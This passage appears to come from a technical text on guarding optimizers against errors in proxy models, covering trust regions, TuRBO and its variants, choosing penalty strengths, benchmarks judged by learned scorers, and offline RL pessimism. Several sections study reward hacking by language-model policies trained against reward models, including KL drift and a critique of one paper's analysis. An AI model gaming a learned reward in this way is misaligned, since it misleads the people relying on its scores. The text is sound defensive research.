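The test reacts to overestimates more than to inaccuracy in general. If the model predicts a gain of 2 and the designer measures 6, ρ is 3 and the region grows, even though the model was off by 4. A ratio somewhat below 1 is normal because of the optimizer's curse.

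Noise can make ρ useless when the steps are small. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.71. With a predicted gain of 0.4, the standard deviation of ρ is then about 1.8. Reducing it to 0.2 would require measuring each design about 78 times. Noise also makes the curse worse, since one lucky result can keep the region centred on the wrong design. It is safer to centre the region on the design with the best model estimate than on the one with the best single measurement.

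### What convergence theory assumes

Under certain assumptions, the loop approaches a point where the true objective has no slope, whatever design it starts from. Theorists call this global convergence, even though the point may be only a local peak.

The main assumption is that the model is fully linear, meaning that its error anywhere in a region of radius Δ is at most κΔ² and the error in its slope is at most κ′Δ, with the same constants κ and κ′ for every region. Suppose the model matches the measurement at the centre, its slope is 2 and κ is 4. With a radius of 1, the predicted gain is 2 and the error could be as large as 4. With a radius of 0.1, the predicted gain is 0.2 and the error is at most 0.04, so ρ is at least 0.8. Unless the slope is zero, shrinking the region therefore eventually produces a successful step. With a fully quadratic model, the error shrinks like Δ³ and the theory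 can also rule out some flat points that are not peaks.

Do and Zhang (2023) explain in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* that derivative-free algorithms don't need this accuracy in every round. They must still be able to restore it within a bounded number of rounds, usually by measuring extra designs around the centre. Those designs have to vary in every direction. If they all lie along one line, the model's slope in the other directions depends on the fitting method rather than the data, as it did for the robot bodies in the first section. A linear model of 60 variables needs at least 61 measurements, and a full quadratic model needs at least 1,891.

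The theory also assumes that the true objective is smooth, which is false in the earlier dose example because the benefit collapses near the maximum dose. The loop still does better there than a lower confidence bound did. Starting from a dose of 0.9 with a radius of 0.1, it would propose the maximum dose, measure a benefit of 0, return to 0.9 and try a smaller step. However, that measurement requires someone to take the maximum dose.

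### Cheap and expensive simulators

Engineers often use the loop when they have two simulators of the same product. Do and Zhang mention a car crash simulation at Ford that took 36 to 160 hours per run, and a simulation of a five-storey steel frame that took 23 days to cover five seconds of ground motion. A simulator with simpler physics may run far faster but be less accurate. The faster simulator can guide the search inside the trust region, while the slower one supplies the measurements.

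Before each search, the engineer corrects the cheap simulator so that its value and slope match those of the expensive one at the current design. Suppose the cheap simulator gives a wing an efficiency of 12 and predicts that making it longer will raise this by 3 per metre. The expensive simulator gives 10 and a fall of 1 per metre. If d is the change in length, the corrected model is

cheap simulator's value − 2 − 4d.

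At the current length, this model gives 10 and a slope of −1, so the search no longer goes in the wrong direction. Further away, the model depends increasingly on the curvature of the fast simulator's predictions, which may be wrong. The ratio test limits how far the search relies on them. Do and Zhang list applications of local methods like this to supersonic aircraft, wings and airfoils.

They also explain why engineers find the method hard to use. Slow simulators often don't supply slopes, so researchers developed versions of the method that need only values. The results depend on carefully chosen thresholds for ρ and factors for resizing the region, so the engineer needs expertise in optimization as well as wing design. The method also treats the slower simulator as the truth, so if both simulators leave out an effect, ρ can be close to 1 at every step despite the omission.

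Many engineers instead fit one model to the whole design space. Some do this before optimizing. Do and Zhang call this approach model-then-optimize and warn that it relies on the strong assumption that the model is already accurate enough. Most recent applications that combine simulators use a global model, and many alternate between measuring and refitting. This alternating approach is called Bayesian optimization when the model is probabilistic, and researchers added trust regions to it for a different reason.

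### TuRBO

Bayesian optimization usually relies on a Gaussian process, a model that predicts both a value and a standard deviation for each design. The model has a length scale for each variable, which is roughly how far that variable must change to matter. To choose the next design, the algorithm maximizes a score that rewards both a good predicted value and high uncertainty.

With many variables, almost every design is far from all the measured ones, so uncertainty is high nearly everywhere and the search keeps jumping to remote designs. Santoni, Raponi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB*, put the limit of the standard method at around 15 variables.

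David Eriksson and colleagues introduced TuRBO (trust region Bayesian optimization) in 2019 to deal with this. They blamed the poor results on excessive exploration and on models that assume the objective behaves in the same way everywhere. TuRBO searches a box around the best design so far, after rescaling every variable to run from 0 to 1. If the box has a base side length L and variable i has a length scale λᵢ, its side along that variable is

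Lᵢ = Lλᵢ / (λ₁λ₂…λ_D)^(1/D),

where D is the number of variables. With two variables, length scales of 0.2 and 0.8 and L at 0.4, the sides are 0.2 and 0.8. The box is narrow where the objective changes quickly and wide where it changes slowly, while its volume stays at L^D. Even a large box excludes nearly everything when D is high. With 60 variables and L at 0.8, it covers less than two millionths of the space.

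Inside the box, TuRBO uses Thompson sampling. It draws a random function from the Gaussian process, one plausible version of the objective, and measures the candidate that does best on that function. A measurement counts as a success if it beats the best design so far. With the usual settings, L starts at 0.8 and doubles after three successes in a row, up to a maximum of 1.6. If there are at least four variables and the algorithm measures one design at a time, L halves after D failures in a row. Once L falls below about 0.008, TuRBO abandons the box and restarts from new random designs.

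TuRBO can also run several boxes at once. It then treats them as competing options and allocates more measurements to the promising ones, as *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization* describes.

TuRBO's resizing rule never compares a measurement with its prediction. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 4.0 three times in a row and each measured gain is 0.6. TuRBO counts three successes and doubles the box, whereas the ratio test would have shrunk the region each time. Near a peak, the box can shrink even when the model is perfectly accurate, because no nearby point is better and each attempt counts as a failure.

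TuRBO's box therefore reflects how well the search is progressing rather than how reliable the model is. Within the box, Thompson sampling favors uncertain designs, which is the opposite of pessimism. Measuring every proposed design keeps TuRBO from exploiting errors in its model, and using the same box with a fixed dataset would remove that protection. When measurements are available, a designer can calculate ρ from TuRBO's records without extra measurements, using the model's average prediction for each proposed design.

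### Tests against other methods

Santoni and colleagues, who had not developed TuRBO, compared it with its competitors. One member of the team, Raponi, had co-developed a competing method. They tested five kinds of Bayesian optimization for many variables against ordinary Bayesian optimization, random search and the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES, using 24 standard functions with 10, 20, 40 and 60 variables. Each run had a budget of 10 measurements per variable plus 50, or 650 with 60 variables. TuRBO did particularly well across many combinations of function, dimension and budget, and the researchers concluded that trust regions were the most promising way to improve the standard method. The best algorithm still depended on the shape of the function and on how much of the budget was left.

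TuRBO restarts only after its box has halved seven times, which takes at least 7D measurements under the usual settings. A budget of about 10D therefore allows at most one restart, so the benchmark mainly tests a single local search and shows little about restarts.

Tang and Paulson (2026) later tested whether a smaller box makes the model inside it reliable, in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*. They point out that the typical distance between two random designs in a D-dimensional box with side length L grows in proportion to L√D. If the Gaussian process's length scale doesn't grow with that distance, the model treats the designs as unrelated, and measuring one gives almost no information about the others. If the length scale is much larger than the box, the model treats the objective as nearly flat there and can miss real detail.

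A calculation with their model shows the size of the effect. With 60 variables and every length scale at 0.5, two designs a typical distance apart have these correlations:

| Side of the box, L | Typical distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.53 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 0.0125 | 0.04 | 0.995 |

The same model therefore goes from learning almost nothing to assuming almost no variation during a single search. TuRBO re-estimates its length scales as data arrive, which could correct this, but Tang and Paulson argue that the estimates are unstable when there are many length scales and few measurements. Their experiments start with only 10 measurements for up to 100 variables.

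Their variant, AdaScale-TuRBO, gives the length scales a prior that grows in proportion to L√D. They compared it with TuRBO and three other methods on three artificial functions, using 500 measurements for 50 variables and 1,000 for 100, and on a 60-variable problem of planning a rover's path. AdaScale-TuRBO had the best median result over 10 runs in every test. A version of TuRBO that adjusted the length scales for the number of variables but not for the size of the box did about as well as the original. That supports their explanation, although no independent group has yet repeated the comparison.

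*Scalable Neural Network-based Blackbox Optimization* (Koratikere and Leifsson, 2025) presents SNBO, an algorithm that uses no uncertainty estimates. It fits an ordinary neural network, spreads candidates around the best design so far and measures the one with the best prediction. Like TuRBO, it resizes the search range by counting successes and failures. The table gives the median final value over 10 runs on three test functions, with 500 measurements for 10 variables and 1,000 for 50 variables. Lower is better, and the best possible value is 0.

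| Function and variables | Global Bayesian optimization | TuRBO | SNBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley, 10 | 2.83 | 1.86 | 0.0007 |
| Ackley, 50 | 4.66 | 4.96 | 0.23 |
| Rastrigin, 10 | 39.9 | 24.4 | 7.1 |
| Rastrigin, 50 | 429.8 | 174.6 | 4.5 |
| Levy, 10 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| Levy, 50 | 9.49 | 9.63 | 0.91 |

TuRBO did far better than the global method on Rastrigin, but the two performed similarly on the other two functions. The global method was a recent version that adjusts its length scales for the number of variables, so part of TuRBO's original advantage may have come from comparison with badly scaled models.

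SNBO's lead suggests that a loop can work without an uncertainty estimate if it measures every proposal. Part of that lead may come from the test functions. With 50 variables, SNBO changes about 7 at a time on average, while TuRBO changes about 20. Rastrigin is a sum with one term per variable, so an algorithm can improve it a few variables at a time. SNBO was also less dependable than the medians suggest. Its worst run on the 10-variable Levy function ended at 13.9, compared with 3.2 for TuRBO.

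The published pseudocode for SNBO probably has an error in the line that enlarges the range. It takes the larger of the doubled range and the maximum, so three successes would always push the range to its maximum or beyond. It should presumably take the smaller of the two.

### Local peaks and restarts

A loop that searches near its best design can settle on a local peak. Restarting may help it find a better one, but Namura and Takemori (2024), in *Regional Expected Improvement for Efficient Trust Region Selection in High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, note that TuRBO chooses the new starting designs at random, without using its earlier measurements. It may use hundreds of measurements to find the same peak again.

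They instead fit a model to all past measurements and use it to choose the next box-shaped region. For each candidate box, they average the expected improvement over its volume. Expected improvement is how much a design is expected to beat the best one so far, counting worse outcomes as zero. Suppose one box has an expected improvement of 5 in 2 percent of its volume and 0 elsewhere, while another has an expected improvement of 1 in 60 percent of its volume and 0 elsewhere. The averages are 0.1 and 0.6, so the algorithm chooses the second box, although the most promising design is in the first. This makes sense because the loop will take many measurements in whichever box it chooses. The researchers report that the change improved TuRBO on practical problems.

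Saroj, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Guided Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization (MG-TuRBO) for High Dimensions*, also use past measurements to choose restarts. They cluster the measured designs, discard the clearly poor clusters, and restart from the best design in the cluster with the highest score. The score combines the quality of a cluster's best design with a bonus for clusters that contain few measurements.

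They tested this on traffic simulators, adjusting the inputs until the simulated vehicle counts matched real ones. The measure of mismatch for each count is

√(2(simulated − observed)²/(simulated + observed)),

and the objective is its average over all the counts. On a road network in Chattanooga with 14 inputs, each method had 100 simulator runs, and the researchers repeated the experiment 10 times. Using Thompson sampling, TuRBO reached a median mismatch of 1.01 and the memory-guided version about 1.06. Standard Bayesian optimization reached 1.28 at best, and a genetic algorithm finished above 3. Memory gave no advantage here.

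On a Nashville network with 84 inputs and 1,500 simulator runs, the memory-guided version ended at about 3.1 and TuRBO at about 3.2. Both used a selection rule that gradually shifts from exploration to exploitation. If every observed count were 1,000 vehicles, these would be errors of roughly 100 and 104 vehicles. Saroj and colleagues ran each method only once on this network, so the difference could easily be chance. The genetic algorithm ended at about 4.8, and its gap from the other two is more convincing.

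The settings also gave memory more chances to help than usual. Saroj and colleagues halved the box after 5 failures in a row instead of the usual 84, and TuRBO restarted 20 times. With the usual settings, 1,500 runs would have allowed two restarts at most.

The scoring formula favours known good clusters more strongly than the description suggests. With the published weights, a cluster gets up to 0.7 points for quality but at most about 0.12 for having few measurements. A cluster therefore can't get the top score if its best design is worse than the overall best by more than about 0.2 standard deviations of the clusters' best values, however few measurements it has. A designer who wants restarts to explore new areas would need to change the weights.

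### What the measurements cost

A budget of 650 measurements is small for a benchmark, but Ford's crash simulations take 36 to 160 hours each, so running 650 of them one after another would take 2.7 to 12 years. Running many at once is faster, but the algorithm then has to choose each whole batch before it sees any of that batch's results.

Reducing the effort spent on each measurement can turn the measurement into another proxy. The traffic study ran each set of inputs with only one random pattern of simulated traffic, so the optimizer could favour inputs that happened to suit that pattern. Repeating the runs with other patterns would have revealed this, but using five patterns would have required five times as many runs.

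Real-world measurements can also do damage. A patient who takes the wrong dose, for example, may not recover. Starting with a small region helps only if small changes are safe, and the ratio test can reveal a harmful step only after it has been tried. If the designer has a separate model of the danger, the loop can reject any design whose pessimistic estimate of the danger exceeds a safety limit. This requires a trustworthy estimate of uncertainty, which the loop otherwise doesn't need because it measures every proposal. If no such estimate exists and even one bad trial is unacceptable, the designer has to learn from a fixed record instead.

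### Limiting each step does not limit the total distance

Some reinforcement learning algorithms also use trust regions. Trust-region policy optimization, a forerunner of PPO, limits the KL divergence between each policy and the next, often to about 0.01 nats. It estimates each update's effect from actions the current policy has just taken, so the estimate becomes unreliable if the new policy behaves very differently. After each update, the algorithm collects new actions and centers the trust region on the new policy.

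This procedure doesn't limit how far the policy can move from its starting point over many updates. Suppose a policy chooses a number from a normal distribution, and each update moves the average by 0.14 standard deviations, which reaches the single-step limit of 0.01 nats. After 100 updates in the same direction, the average has moved by 14 standard deviations. The divergence from the original policy grows with the square of that distance, so it is now 100 nats, or 10,000 times the single-step limit.

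PPO also doesn't limit the total change over many updates. It usually removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20 percent in one update, but a response with a probability of one in a million could still reach one in ten after 64 updates of at most 20 percent each. This is how the summarization policy that Xu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty could end up so far from where it started.

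Moving far from the starting point is less dangerous in a design loop than in policy training on a learned reward model, because the loop measures the true objective at every step. Policy training also takes new samples at every step, but the same reward model scores them, so its errors remain after every update. A penalty on the total distance from the starting policy addresses this. Alternatively, the designer can ask people to rate a sample of responses after each limited move, compare their ratings with the predicted gain, and retrain the reward model before the next move.

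## Setting the strength of the safeguard and checking the result

Every safeguard has a setting that controls how far the optimizer can go, such as the weight of a penalty, the radius of a trust region or the number of samples in best-of-N. The optimizer exploits the proxy's errors if the setting is too weak, and returns something close to what the designer already had if it is too strong. The best setting gives the highest true objective, which the designer can't see during the search.

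The proxy score does not help in choosing the strength of the safeguard. Suppose the search maximizes r(x) − λu(x), where r is the proxy score, u is the estimated uncertainty and λ is the strength of the penalty. Reducing λ never lowers the proxy score of the design the search finds or the best penalized score, so zero is the best strength by either measure. For example, the walking robots had high imagined rewards under weak penalties but collided frequently.

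### Ways to choose the strength

The easiest choice is a published default. Trabucco and colleagues used a step size of 0.05 for all continuous designs and 2.0 for all discrete ones. They chose the largest step at which the search still increased the proxy's score, a test that needs no true values.

A default can work for one model and fail for another trained the same way. Ma and Zhao trained two deliberately pessimistic models to choose settings for a classifier, using the same data source, method and training procedure. They then repeatedly used each model to pick the best of 100 candidates. One model's picks fell short of its predictions by more than the allowed tolerance 30 percent of the time, while the other's picks were safe.

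A normalized constraint sets the limit in a unit that means the same thing on every problem. If someone doubles all the scores of a reward model, the designer has to double the KL weight to get the same policy, but a limit of 5 nats needs no change. The threshold τ in conservative objective models is also normalized, because it is expressed in standard deviations of the measured values. Even with a common unit, the designer still has to find out how much drift is safe for a particular proxy. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, a pessimistic ensemble was safe with a KL weight of 0.01, while a single reward model needed 0.2.

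Offline model selection chooses the setting from the existing record. For example, a designer could train the proxy on the worst 80 percent of the designs and see which safeguard strength ranks the remaining 20 percent most accurately. In reinforcement learning, the designer can use recorded decisions to estimate the reward each candidate policy would have earned. Both tests need no new measurements, but their reliability depends on what the record covers, and it doesn't include the new designs that the optimizer would produce.

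Ma and Zhao found that a safety margin set using random candidates can fail on the candidates an optimizer selects. They measured 120 randomly chosen candidates and set the margin by conformal prediction, a standard statistical method, so that at most 20 percent of random candidates should turn out worse than their prediction minus the margin. This held for new random candidates, but up to 99 percent of candidates selected using the proxy fell below that limit. When Ma and Zhao took the 120 measurements on selected candidates instead, the rate stayed at or below 15 percent in all 16 configurations they tried.

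The remaining option is to reserve a few real measurements for testing the optimizer's own proposals. Even a handful can distinguish a setting that is much too weak from one that is much too strong.

### A worked example with three strengths

Suppose the best recorded design is worth 10, and x is the distance of a new design from it. The proxy predicts a value of 10 + 2x. The true value, which the designer doesn't know, is 10 + 2x − 0.5x². If the designer subtracts a penalty of λx² from the prediction, the resulting score is highest at x = 1/λ. The designer tries three values of λ, builds each proposed design three times and measures the results.

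| Strength λ | Distance x | Predicted value | Measured values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 6.9, 7.2, 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 11.4, 12.1, 12.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 10.1, 10.3, 10.8 | 10.4 |

At λ = 0.2, the search has overoptimized. The predicted value of its chosen design is twice that of the best recorded design, but the actual value is lower than that of the best recorded design. At λ = 5, the prediction is accurate, but if recorded designs typically lie 0.3 apart, the search has stayed among the recorded designs. The middle strength is the best of the three, although its prediction is 2 too high.

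Choosing the penalty by proxy score would lead to the weakest one, and choosing it by the proxy's accuracy would lead to the strongest, so neither method would have selected the middle row. Accuracy here is the ratio of measured to predicted gain, which is useful for resizing a trust region. It is 1.0 for the strongest penalty and 0.5 for the middle one, but the strongest penalty gets the better ratio because the search hardly moves, which leaves the proxy little room for error.

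Nine measurements are enough here because the differences are large. Single measurements vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so each average has a standard error of about 0.35. The gap of 1.6 between the two better settings is more than three times the standard error of their difference. If two settings had averaged 12.0 and 11.8, the designer couldn't have told which was better, but the choice would have mattered less.

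In this example, a penalty that is too weak does more harm than one that is too strong. Halving the best strength from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the distance to 4, where the true value is back to 10 and the gain is lost. If the strength is doubled to 1 instead, the distance halves and the true value is 11.5, which keeps three quarters of the gain. A designer who is unsure should lean towards the stronger penalty when the proxy's error grows quickly with distance, as it does here.

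The optimizer's curse also applies to the best of the three averages. If all three settings had been equally good, that average would have overstated the value by about 0.3. The designer should build the chosen design again and report only the new measurements.

### Checking the optimizer's own output

The most informative check is a plot of the proxy score and the true score against optimization pressure, which can be the number of gradient steps, the KL divergence from the starting policy or the N in best-of-N. The designer saves the optimizer's output at several points, for example after 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps, and scores a random sample from each. The safeguard is working if both scores rise, and failing if the proxy score rises while the true score falls. If both are flat from the start, the safeguard is probably too strong. The plot should show scores in their original units, since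 dividing by a starting value close to zero can produce huge, meaningless numbers.

The second check is whether the estimated uncertainty predicts error on those same outputs. The designer ranks them by uncertainty and by how much the proxy overestimated each one, then compares the rankings. The outputs should all come from the same point in the search, because uncertainty and error both tend to grow as the search continues and would correlate even if the estimate were useless at any given point. With 30 outputs, a rank correlation has to be above about 0.36 to stand out from chance. The designer also examines the worst overestimates. If their estimated uncertainty is low, increasing the penalty's weight will not fix the problem.

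Testing random candidates can't replace testing the ones the optimizer picks. Ma and Zhao trained two simple linear models in the same way on the same task, and the models overestimated 24.7 and 25.2 percent of random candidates by more than the tolerance. When each model picked the candidate with the highest prediction out of 1,000, the first never picked one it had overestimated by that much, and the second always did. The results differed because only the second model's large overestimates were among the candidates with the highest predictions.

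*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbots. It proves that scores on a fixed benchmark can't reliably distinguish four outcomes of optimizing against a reward model. The proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, the benchmark and the KL weight the same. Ranking accuracy, win rates and calibration on the benchmark then also stay the same, because the benchmark contains no information about which responses the trained policy will write.

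Ma and Zhao's alternative is to repeat the whole selection. In each round, the designer draws a new pool of candidates and measures the one that the proxy scores highest. If 300 rounds produce no failures, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would produce 300 successes in a row only about 5 percent of the time. At the same confidence, 59 rounds without a failure are enough to show that the rate is below 5 percent. Twenty rule out only rates above 14 percent, but a laboratory with slow experiments may not be able to run more.

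Stronger claims require many more measurements. On one simulated problem, Ma and Zhao wanted at most a 10 percent chance that the proxy's pick from 100 candidates would be clearly worse than the best of them. That took 600 measurements to train the proxy and 6,742 to check it. The check applies only to one trained model and one source of candidates, so it no longer holds once the designer retrains the model or changes the source. In 24 tests where the objective had changed, repeating a smaller check of 120 measurements restored a valid guarantee every time.

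Only real measurements count in these checks. Some design loops add the proxy's predictions to the dataset as if someone had measured them. Ma and Zhao construct a case with two candidates in which such a loop confirms the worse one with certainty, without any measurements. They also recount a real dispute over an autonomous laboratory that reported making dozens of new compounds with guidance from a model's rankings. Independent experts re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known.

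When the true objective is too expensive to measure, the designer needs a judge built independently of the proxy. A physical simulation is better than a second network fitted to the same data, and human raters who didn't label the training comparisons are better than a larger reward model trained on those comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they switched to a judge that wasn't trained on the proxies' data. Any judge has some noise, so one score per output may not be enough.

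The designer should also write down a stopping rule before the run begins. Without one, the designer may be tempted to continue while the proxy score is rising, or to report a checkpoint that scored well by luck. For example, the designer could measure ten outputs at each checkpoint and stop when their average falls more than two standard errors of the difference below the best earlier average, which is a fall of about 0.54 with the noise in the worked example. The designer would then go back to the best checkpoint and measure ten new outputs from it. In the medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, even a rough rule like this could have avoided much of the training after the gold score peaked.

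### Benchmarks that use a learned model as the judge

The published evidence for these methods doesn't always pass the same checks. Trabucco and colleagues tested conservative objective models on seven design tasks, three of which use another learned model to score the proposals. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, scores the superconductors, and neural networks score the fluorescent proteins and the longer DNA sequences. A high score on these tasks may reflect either a good design or an error in the scoring model.

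Kim and colleagues list 20 scientific design tasks, 12 of which use a learned scorer, and they name inaccurate scorers as a limitation of the whole category. Some engineering tasks have the same weakness, including one on vehicle crashworthiness, where a fitted formula replaces the crash simulation.

*Design-Bench* (2022), which introduced the tasks, trains its learned scorers on a larger dataset than the optimization methods receive, one that includes better designs. This gives the scorer some data from the region the optimizer is trying to reach. But the scorer's data also include the method's training data, so the scorer and the method's model can learn the same errors, as members of an ensemble do. The scorer can also be mediocre on ordinary data. For ChEMBL, a drug-design task, the chosen scorer was a random forest that had outperformed several neural networks, and its predictions had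 a rank correlation of 0.71 with held-out measurements.

Random forests are especially prone to overrating designs unlike their training data. Each tree splits a variable's range into intervals and makes one prediction per interval, and the last interval has no outer limit. If a variable ran from 0 to 1 in the training data, a design with a value of 50 gets the same prediction as an otherwise identical one with a value of 1. A real material with that composition might not exist, but the forest would still give it a respectable score. Plain gradient ascent had the highest superconductor score in the earlier comparison with newer methods, but because a random forest did the scoring, this is weak evidence that unguarded search is safe.

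Reporting the best of 128 proposals adds another bias. If all 128 were equally good and the scorer's errors were independent with standard deviation σ, the best score would be about 2.6σ too high on average. A method that proposes 128 varied designs gets this full boost, while a cautious one whose proposals are nearly identical gets much less.

Audits of these scorers are hard to find. The most direct one is in an appendix to *ExPT* (2023), a paper on designing experiments from few examples. *ExPT* compared the superconductor scorer's predictions with the recorded values, found only a weak correlation and dropped the task. It also dropped the hopping-robot task, because the scorer gives values inconsistent with the dataset even though it uses a simulation, and the ChEMBL task, because all methods got nearly the same result.

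The protein task has a problem similar to ChEMBL's. Eight of the ten methods in Trabucco and colleagues' comparison scored 0.864 or 0.865 on it, so the task is of little use for distinguishing a good method from an average one.

Three of the original seven tasks remain after leaving out the hopping robot and the three tasks with learned scorers. Two involve robot bodies scored by simulation, and the third involves short DNA sequences, where every possible sequence has been measured in the laboratory. The main conclusion about conservative models still holds on these tasks. The models prevented a serious failure on the Ant body and slightly reduced performance on the DNA task. A designer comparing newer methods should give these three tasks the most weight and look for closed-form tests such as the Ehrlich functions, which imitate some of the difficulties of biological sequences and have exactly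 known values.

### Can more caution make later training worse?

A designer might train a policy cautiously on a fixed dataset and then continue training it against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox*, a workshop paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), reports that a more cautious start is less safe.

One experiment trained Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimization, which fits a policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. A coefficient β controls how strongly this method holds the policy to its starting point, and the experiment used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. Each resulting policy was then trained on grade-school math problems to raise its average score from three smaller reward models, while exact checking of the answers measured the true objective. Cumulative damage from reward hacking rose with β, from 31.1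 to 43.0 to 145.8.

The paper tests only three conditions. Three numbers can be ordered in six ways, so a perfect increase happens by chance one time in six, yet the paper reports a p-value below 0.05. It reports no variation between repeated runs. The curve it fits to find an ideal β has three free parameters and only three points to fit, so the perfect fit is automatic, as the researchers acknowledge.

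During the second stage of training, the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting policy is proportional to the same β. The most cautious policy therefore had both a different starting point and a different penalty, and the results don't establish which caused the damage.

The damage score is hard to interpret. At each step, the researchers divide the proxy score and the true accuracy by their starting values, then subtract the second ratio from the first to get a gap. The damage score counts only positive gaps. A negative gap means that true accuracy grew more, relative to its start, than the proxy score did. The gap was negative for most of the run, and the paper interprets this as the proxy overestimating performance, which is the opposite of what its own definition implies.

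For the least cautious policy, the gap reached about minus three million, which a starting accuracy of zero would explain. The formula divides by the starting accuracy, adding a constant of roughly 0.00000012 so that the divisor is never exactly zero. With a starting accuracy of zero, a later accuracy of 36 percent would become three million, and the largest number in the experiment, ignoring its sign, would reflect an improvement in the answers. The three damage scores are also comparable only if the starting values were similar.

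According to Sahoo and colleagues, a high β reduces the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, and the narrower policy then finds the reward models' errors faster. But the measured entropies were nearly identical, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most cautious policy had slightly more entropy after the second stage than before it. The paper's conclusion also says that low entropy pushes responses away from the reward models' training data, but the most cautious policy's responses were closer to those data than the other policies' responses were. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09.

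The proof sketch contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. According to the proposition, entropy does not rise with β, but the sketch uses β as a temperature and relies on the correct fact that entropy does not fall as temperature rises. For example, suppose two responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0. When β is 0.310, the better response has a probability of 96 percent and the entropy is 0.16 nats. When β is 2.379, its probability is 60 percent and the entropy is 0.67 nats. If the starting policy doesn't give all responses equal probability, entropy can move either way as β rises, so the general claim needs a different argument.

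The idea that cautious early training can cause trouble later is still worth testing. A better experiment would vary the two penalties separately, repeat each run several times and plot accuracy in percent. Until then, the paper is not a good reason to weaken a safeguard.

### Where the caution falls

The amount of pessimism may matter less than how evenly it is applied to similar situations. Suppose a robot arm has two mirror-image tasks, reaching left and reaching right, and in both, move A is worth 0.6 and move B is worth 0.5. The data contain 10,000 examples of each move on the right, but on the left they contain only 100 of A and 10,000 of B. If the learner subtracts 2/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of examples, it chooses A on the right (0.58 against 0.48) but B on the left (0.48 against 0.40). Subtracting another 0.5 from every estimate would make the learner far more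 pessimistic without changing either choice.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, prove a general version of this. They consider an infinitely wide network that learns pessimistic action values in some situations and then acts in others related to them by a symmetry, such as a rotation. If the values respect the symmetry and the best action stands out enough, the policy can be optimal in the new situations no matter how pessimistic the values are. They also construct cases where mild pessimism that breaks the symmetry produces a worse policy than extreme pessimism that respects it.

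The test used a simulated two-jointed arm whose shoulder could sit anywhere on a circle. The network learned to control the arm from four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and was then tested on moving it to the centre from other positions. The table gives the average return in these new positions, where a perfect policy's return is about 1.

| Largest underestimate of an action's value | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
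|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

The last row exaggerates the effect of asymmetry on new situations, because that network did badly in the training positions too, with a return of 0.51. The third row is a fairer comparison, since both networks had perfect returns in training.

In ordinary offline learning, the dataset determines where the pessimism applies, so the designer has to impose the symmetry, usually by adding rotated copies of the data. Weltevrede and colleagues did better by training on the original data alone and penalizing the policy whenever it responded differently to a situation and its rotated copy. With a dataset of mixed quality, the return in new positions was 0.34 with neither method, 0.68 with rotated copies and 0.96 with the penalty. The designer must know the symmetry in advance, and a wrong one would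 force the policy to treat different situations as the same. So far the evidence comes from this one simulated task.

### Collecting data at the edge of the known region

If the designer can take new measurements before retraining, a strong safeguard has another drawback, because a policy that stays among familiar states collects little new information. Measuring where the proxy predicts the best results can also be inefficient. On Ma and Zhao's simulated problem, that strategy needed 1,800 training measurements before the proxy could pass their check, compared with 600 when measurements were spread uniformly. Some runs settled on a deceptive region and kept measuring there.

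In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) aim for a chosen, moderate level of uncertainty, where data are informative and a robot can still return to familiar states. They train the policy entirely in a simulator and don't change it while it collects data, so they can test its behaviour beforehand.

A simple reward for being at the edge doesn't work, because the robot goes to one point there and stays, a failure they call parking. Their reward therefore depends on movement. If U(s) is the uncertainty in state s and Δ is the robot's next step, the added reward is

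α(s)⟨∇U(s), Δ⟩ + β(s)⟨W∇U(s), Δ⟩,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is large when two directions agree. The first term rewards steps towards higher uncertainty when the robot is below the target level and towards lower uncertainty when it is above. At the target, α is 0 and β is 1. The matrix W turns the direction of rising uncertainty by 90 degrees, so the second term rewards movement along the edge. If uncertainty rises to the east at a rate of 1, a step of 0.1 south earns 0.1, a step north loses 0.1, and standing still earns nothing.

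In a two-dimensional navigation task, the policy circled the uncertain area with few unsafe steps, while a policy with the simpler reward stayed near one part of the edge. When the researchers added a reward for reaching a goal, their policy explored first and headed for the goal near the end of the episode. These tests measured where the robot went but did not test whether the data it collected would improve a later policy.

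The researchers also defined the uncertainty with an exact formula, whereas a real robot would have to use an estimate. The safety argument requires that estimate to be at least as large as the simulator's true error everywhere. With more than two dimensions, there are many directions along the edge, and the robot could keep circling one narrow track. The designer must also choose a target level below the point where the simulator's errors become dangerous, and finding that point takes real measurements.

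## Variables and effects that no model represented

The uncertainty estimates in the earlier sections all depend on variables a designer chose to give the model. But an optimizer can change things the model doesn't describe, or cause harm that nobody included in the scores. A safeguard's options depend on whether the omission is in the model or in the scores.

### Three kinds of gap

The drag model in the first section predicts a car's drag from its outer shape. Suppose the search proposes a roof that slopes more steeply than any in the data. Uncertainty penalties and trust regions are meant for this case, where the model represents the variable but the proposed value is outside the range of the data.

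Now suppose the search adds a sharp crease to the door. The crease is part of the shape, so the model receives it as an input. But the training scores measure only drag, so the design's score doesn't drop if the crease is impossible to stamp.

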